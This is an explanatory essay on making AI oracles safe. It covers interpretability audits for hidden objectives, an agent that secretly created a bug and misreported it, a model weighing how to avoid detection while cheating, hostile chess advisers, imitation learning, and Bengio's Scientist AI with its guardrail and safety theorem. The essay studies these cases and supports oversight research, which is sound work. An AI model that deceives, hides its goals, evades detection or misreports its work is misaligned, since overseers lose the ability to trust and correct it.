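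Anthropic tried the tool on a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one that liked chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits. With the tool, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data that had created the motive. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The tool helped, but the auditor still usually failed, even though the model certainly had a hidden objective. Alice wouldn't know whether her oracle had one, so she could conclude little from a failed search.

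The tool has also found something like the score-seeking oracle outside deliberate experiments. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. A similar finding about an oracle would justify stopping and investigating. Checking every answer this way is less practical, because the tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation it reads, and a long answer involves many activations.

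It may also be possible to change a model's reasoning to fit what it would say about itself. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained the model only on the reflection. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. They asked the model for a progress report without mentioning reflection, and scored the report from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the ethical concepts that training had strengthened raised the score to 0.22.

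So training a model on explanations can affect what it does when nobody asks for one. The researchers had a list of ethical principles to base the reflections on. A similar method could teach an oracle to value accuracy, but no comparable text describes the best way to forecast prices. An oracle that reasoned only in ways people could already write down might also lose much of its advantage over them.

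### Concepts that people lack

All these tools express a model's activity in human words, which works only if suitable words exist or people can learn new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine uses from the concepts people understand. People may not understand some of the machine's concepts at first but could learn them with effort or a good teacher. Alien concepts are those that affect the machine's behaviour but that nobody could translate.

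Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful position the principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class or, in its weak form, most of it. They model the idea on the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps human understanding is general in the same way, and people with enough time, notes and good explanations could follow any reasoning of the relevant kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave open how to define the class of intelligences it covers. But they argue that some version of it has to be true for the study of model internals to succeed.

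Even the strong form might not help Alice much, because people could take ten years to understand a forecast that comes due on Friday. With the weak form, people might understand most behaviour but not the part that matters. If "most" is measured by the share of variation explained, a nearly complete explanation could omit an objective that affects one answer in a million, because that objective contributes almost nothing to the share.

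But Alice doesn't need to understand everything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alice would have to follow the whole method if she wanted to learn how to forecast wheat, but to decide whether to trust the oracle, she mainly needs to know whether it picks answers for their accuracy or for their effects. Accuracy and effects are human concepts, even if the forecasting relies on concepts that aren't. The goal of a very strange system may be easier to recognise than its methods, but the evidence so far comes from language models, which learned from human writing and may be unusually easy to describe in words.

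Chess provides some evidence about a system that didn't learn from people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules. Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that human games didn't seem to contain. They kept those that a second program could learn from examples, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind.

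The experiment shows that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a machine. But it involved only four players, all among the best in the world, and the concepts were chosen because they were teachable. The players also learned from examples, and someone can learn to choose the right move this way without being able to state the steps that lead to it. Alice needs to know those steps, or at least the aim behind them.

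The boundary can also shift without a teaching programme. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) report that top players seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's habits, such as pushing a pawn up the edge of the board more often. They expect its play to look less alien as people learn from it. But they also mention databases of perfect play for every position with six pieces or fewer, in which some moves look bizarre to experts even though they are certainly correct.

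Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression: people understand a set of facts when they can derive them from something much shorter. By that standard, some correct moves may have no explanation much shorter than the exhaustive search that found them. If some economic forecasts are like that, an honest oracle could tell Alice only that it had checked the cases, and her difficulty wouldn't come from lacking a concept or from the oracle trying to hide one.

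### Following only advice that people understand

One response is to act only on advice that people can understand. Miller and colleagues, who include Armstrong, credit this idea to Yampolskiy's earlier work and propose testing it with chess. A player receives advice from a program far stronger than she is. The advice may be meant to help her win or to make her lose, and she knows only the probability of each. That probability is set so that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. The experiment would test whether she could do better still by following only some of it. They report no results.

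Some invented winning chances show how the policy might work.

| The player's policy | If the program is friendly | If the program is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 50% | 50% |
| Follow all advice | 90% | 10% |
| Follow only advice she understands | 60% | 45% |

If she rejects moves she doesn't understand, she loses most of the benefit of a friendly program but also avoids most of a hostile program's traps. With these numbers, following only the moves she understands is the best policy if the chance that the program is friendly is between about 33% and 54%. Below that range she should ignore the advice, and above it she should follow all of it.

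The policy depends on how well her understanding protects her. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile program to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and the damage appears only several moves later. If better traps reduce her chances against a hostile program from 45% to 35%, following only the moves she understands is never the best policy, however likely the program is to be hostile. A move she can understand isn't necessarily a good one, and the gap between the two is likely to grow as the adviser gets stronger.

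A friendly chess program may have to suggest a weaker move that looks sensible to the player instead of the best one. It can't prove its good intentions by explaining its advice, because a hostile program can give the same explanation. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile program argue in front of the player, so that each can point out flaws in the other's advice. They also think chess could partially test the counterfactual oracle.

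Such a test would be useful, but a forecast can't be inspected in the way a chess move can. A player can look ahead from a suggested move, an engineer can work through a design, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. A forecast of £80 contains no steps to check. If Alice acted only on answers she understood, she would have to reject every bare number or ask the oracle for its reasons. If she asked for reasons, she would be deciding which forecasts to trust based on text that the reward doesn't score.

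## Designs that try to make the reasoning explicit too

When an oracle adds an explanation to a finished forecast, nobody can score the explanation against an outcome. Two other designs use readable steps to reach their answers. One predicts how a person would reason, step by step. The other, Scientist AI, proposes explicit theories about the world and calculates its answer from them.

A single question shows how these designs differ. In March, Alice wants to know the chance that wheat will cost more than £200 a tonne at the end of June. The trade minister of a large exporting country has promised not to ban exports, but the country's government has been quietly buying grain. A ban would probably push the price above £200.

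### Predicting a person's next step

To build an imitator, engineers collect a good analyst's working notes and train a model to predict each line from the question and the lines before it. The penalty for one set of notes is

L = −[log Q(s₁ | x) + log Q(s₂ | x, s₁) + …]

where x is the question, s₁ and s₂ are the analyst's first two lines, and Q is the probability the model gave to each. To answer Alice, the model writes a likely first line, takes that line as input, writes a likely second line, and continues until it reaches a forecast. The notes might start with rainfall, move on to grain stocks and the minister's promise, and end at 20%.

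These designs score every step of the reasoning, while contest entries that predicted human texts scored only the finished text. Engineers can still use erasure by having the analyst answer the question herself on a few random days, without seeing the model's notes, and scoring the model's notes against hers.

Alice can follow every line of the notes, but she can't see how the model selected it. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, an essay about systems that learn by filling in hidden parts of human-made files, says human language will probably give only limited access to the "unimaginably complicated guts" of such a predictor. The model might use the season, the newspaper the analyst reads or her mood after a bad forecast to predict that she will turn to rainfall next. None of this appears in the notes, because the analyst wouldn't write it down.

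This matters most when the model has information the analyst lacks. Suppose the model's training data included shipping records that suggest a ban is likely. If the analyst would have believed the minister, the most accurate imitation will answer as if she is right, and Alice gets 20% even though the model has evidence for a higher figure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that adding "only make true statements" to the request doesn't solve this, because people who are told to be truthful still lie and make mistakes. The essay on self-supervised learning suggests marking some training texts as highly reliable and attaching the same mark to the question. The model might then imitate a more careful analyst, but that analyst could still believe the minister.

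Small departures from the analyst's style of reasoning also add up. If each line independently has a 99% chance of being one she could have written, a 100-line chain has about a 37% chance of containing no departures.

When a task exceeds human ability, the imitator has nothing to copy. An AI that learns only from expert games of Go learns to play like the experts, while AlphaGo surpassed them by training on games it played against itself. If the best wheat forecast is a weighted sum of 4,000 weak signals, no analyst's notes contain that sum. The imitator could still produce a year's worth of notes overnight, or imitate a whole team. Designers could also let the imitated analyst consult a general forecasting program. But her notes would then contain a line such as "the program gives 40%", and the reasoning Alice most wanted to read would be hidden inside the program.

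One argument for imitation is that the system copies people who are themselves fairly safe. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner who leads the work on Scientist AI, questions in *Introducing LawZero* whether it is wise to copy human biases, moral weaknesses and the potential for deception. He and his colleagues add that imitation may not keep a system at human level, since models learn from nearly everybody's writing and many copies can exchange information much faster than people can. These objections are weaker against a model that imitates one carefully chosen analyst, but one person's notes are far too few to train a capable model from scratch.

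The question remains open even within Bengio's group. Michael Cohen, who worked on both of the main Scientist AI papers, also wrote a 2025 article with Marcus Hutter, *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*. The essay on self-supervised learning originally argued that a predictor trained on fixed human data and then frozen could safely answer questions such as how a human might cure Alzheimer's in a world without advanced AI. But its author later became less sure that such a system wouldn't manipulate people, and eventually lost enthusiasm for the approach.

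### How Scientist AI answers a question

Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea is to make AI safe by making it honest, and that this requires changing only the training objective and how engineers process the data.

Software first rewrites each source in the data to record who said what, so "There will be no export ban" becomes "The minister said on 3 March that there would be no export ban." Bengio's group calls this step contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The system can be sure that the minister said there would be no ban, but it has to estimate whether that is true.

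Next, a world model proposes theories that would explain the records. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−length) × P(records | theory)

where the length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Suppose one theory is that the minister means what she said, and another is that she is hiding a planned ban. The second takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the weight. But it makes the government's grain purchases four times as probable. The final weights are therefore in the ratio 8 to 4, or two-thirds and one-third.

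An inference machine then averages the theories' forecasts. If wheat has a 20% chance of exceeding £200 under the first theory and an 80% chance under the second, Alice's answer is

2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%

With these invented numbers, a system that kept only the better-supported theory would have answered 20%. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training allows this overconfidence, because a model that relies entirely on one good explanation can score as well as a model that considers several.

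Nobody can list every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average from practice cases generated by the world model. This could greatly reduce the amount of real data needed if describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. In theory, more computing power brings the network closer to the correct average even without more real data.

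*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rebuilds the design around a single network, the Predictor, which estimates the probability of any statement. It can answer immediately or work with a second model, the Explainer, which suggests statements relevant to the question. If a source makes a claim, the Explainer's suggestions must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor then estimates how likely the suggested statements are, samples combinations of true and false ones, and averages the resulting forecasts. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, describes this as a generator that a neutral estimator checks.

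Alice would see the 40% together with statements such as "The minister is planning a ban" (33% probability). These statements contribute to the forecast, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

Ordinary software, called the scaffold, releases or withholds the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if Alice reads the answer and the probability if she doesn't. It compares the two probabilities on a log-odds scale, where an increase from 1% to 2% counts as about 0.7. If the threshold were 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that caused that increase. People have to specify the harm, and Bengio's group doesn't claim to have solved how to do that well.

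### Goals and self-confirming forecasts

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward for accuracy, and erasure stops it from earning more by influencing events. Scientist AI's designers try to give the Predictor no stake in events. Training fits the Predictor to a fixed set of records, and engineers may not use the effects of released answers to adjust the current Predictor or to choose between versions of it. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions. Each consistent question has only one correct probability, given the records and the starting weights, so a perfectly trained Predictor cannot choose between answers to influence people.

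One option in the 2025 proposal is to ask Scientist AI to assume that someone deletes its answer. This resembles erasure, but nobody has to delete anything, and no score depends on a deletion.

The 2026 version forecasts the real world, where people read the answer. It treats publication as an intervention, written do(·), which means setting one variable directly and working out what follows. A published forecast q should satisfy

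q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where y is the event and x is the context of the question. In other words, q should be a fixed point. In the bank run example, the Predictor would work out what follows from publishing 10%, 60% or 90%, and the scaffold would choose one by a rule that people have written and audited. A rule that prefers less harm would choose 10%. Such a rule still needs the correct idea of what is good for people that Rubi and Johannes warned about, but here it is in code that people can read.

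If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the figure with the smallest mismatch. In the earlier example of an event that happens exactly when the published probability is 50% or less, that figure is 50%, and publishing it would make the event certain. The scaffold can also release no forecast, which seems better in that case.

The Predictor still has to learn how people respond to forecasts. Bengio's group suggests adding to the training data small staged cases in which a forecast influences the result. It is uncertain whether a model could learn from toy cases how depositors or wheat traders would react. Later versions can also train on what happened after earlier forecasts, including the effects of those forecasts.

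The group uses a simple game to illustrate consequence-invariance, the requirement that swapping equally likely futures should leave a predictor unchanged. A counter moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%, so every forecast between those limits is self-confirming. A predictor with a goal could use its forecasts to push the counter towards +5. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it forecasts a 70% chance of moving right at −3, it must forecast 30% at +3. This prevents it from pushing the counter towards +5 from both sides, but it can still push the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

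### How likely training is to go wrong

Real training only approximates the correct average over theories, and the errors might serve a hidden goal. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that theories with hidden goals take longer to write down, so they get less weight. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. But this penalty on theories doesn't directly limit what a neural network does while it approximates them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network would have little computing capacity to spare for scheming, which is plausible but hard to guarantee.

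The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with the network itself. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar total error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

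The result is reassuring only if C and R are both small. The argument for a small R is that a serious harm requires many false safety judgments that fit together. Bengio's group gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

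The group offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a goal that led it to make all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Bengio's group replies that such a Predictor would have to make a consistent pattern of errors on safety questions, which raises its training loss, and that nothing in the training is designed to favour it. This is a reason to expect C to be small, but it doesn't establish how common such Predictors are to begin with.

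Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, which must be true for the safety claim to hold.

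LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. It covers only one Predictor at a time and leaves open what happens when several interact. With counterfactual oracles, that kind of interaction brought back self-confirming forecasts. The 2026 paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any, and it sets requirements for contextualisation without providing a finished algorithm.

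### The wheat question with all three designs

| | Counterfactual oracle | Imitated analyst | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice sees | A probability, assuming nobody reads it | An analyst's likely notes and forecast | A probability, with supporting statements and their probabilities |
| What she can score | Erased forecasts, against the June price | Notes, against those of a real analyst | Published forecasts, against the June price |
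| What she can inspect | The answer | Each written step, but not how the model chose it | The statements and how they combine, but not how the network estimated them |
| What safety depends on | The oracle cares only about its current score, and erasure removes its influence on that score | The model really imitates the analyst, and the analyst is trustworthy | Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them |

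A capable counterfactual oracle might take into account that the minister's promise could be dishonest, but not mention it. The imitator repeats the analyst's judgment of her, even if the model contains better evidence. Scientist AI would give the probability that she is planning a ban, so Alice could substitute her own estimate and recalculate. If Alice thought the chance was one-half instead of one-third, her forecast would rise from 40% to 50%.

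Scientist AI's forecasts are also easier to check against events. They describe a world in which people read them, so Alice can include every published forecast in its track record, while a counterfactual oracle's record contains only the rare forecasts that were erased. But even in June, Alice may not be able to check the supporting statements. If there is no ban, the minister may have been honest in March, or she may have planned a ban and changed her mind.

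### Whether explicit theories stay readable

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to resemble human science, because the weights favour short explanations in which each effect has only a few direct causes. They don't expect the same of the inference machine. The network's estimates will often be like a physicist's instant judgement of where a splash will land, which she can't put into words even though she can write down the equations for flowing water. The proposed remedy is to let users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation. Alice could ask why the chance of a planned ban is one-third and learn about the grain purchases. She could then ask why the purchases count for so much, but she would eventually reach a number that the network can't break down any further.

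Some subjects may not have a short theory. For these, the world model could write out the settings of a specialised prediction program, an option Bengio and colleagues describe as a last resort. If the 4,000 faint signals are the best way to forecast wheat, the theory might be a table of 4,000 weights, and Alice could read every entry and still not understand why the table works.

It is also unclear whether the method works at scale. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers had tried these ways of generating theories only in specialised fields, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than leading AI models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio thinks developers could keep almost all of their current techniques and data. But the design in the 2026 paper doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have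 to train the Predictor from scratch. Adapting an existing model could provide useful evidence about the approach, but the safety argument wouldn't fully apply to the adapted model.

A readable statement might also mean something different inside the network. "The minister is planning a ban" could come to mean "people will believe that the minister is planning a ban", which would often fit the same records. Bengio's group replies that a statement must stay consistent with its translations, paraphrases and contradictions, and with relevant measurements, so a different meaning would make the records harder to explain. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives different answers about a claim and about someone making that claim.

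They also accept that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. In his talk, Bengio said the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Even if he is right, it could withhold the consideration that matters most to Alice.

Ordinary software can do some of the checking without an AI. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that such software can reliably verify a symbolic proof, even if a neural network produced it. Similar software could confirm that Alice's two theories combine to give 40%, but not that the minister has a one-third chance of planning a ban, because that probability depends on evidence about the world.

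But many customers want an AI that acts. According to Wiblin, this was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently, and Bengio now believes he can turn the honest Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents. A user could already build a crude one by repeatedly asking the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. The guardrail is supposed to catch dangerous steps, but it relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so an error in those estimates could affect both the plan and the check. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls, which would help catch errors the Predictor misses.
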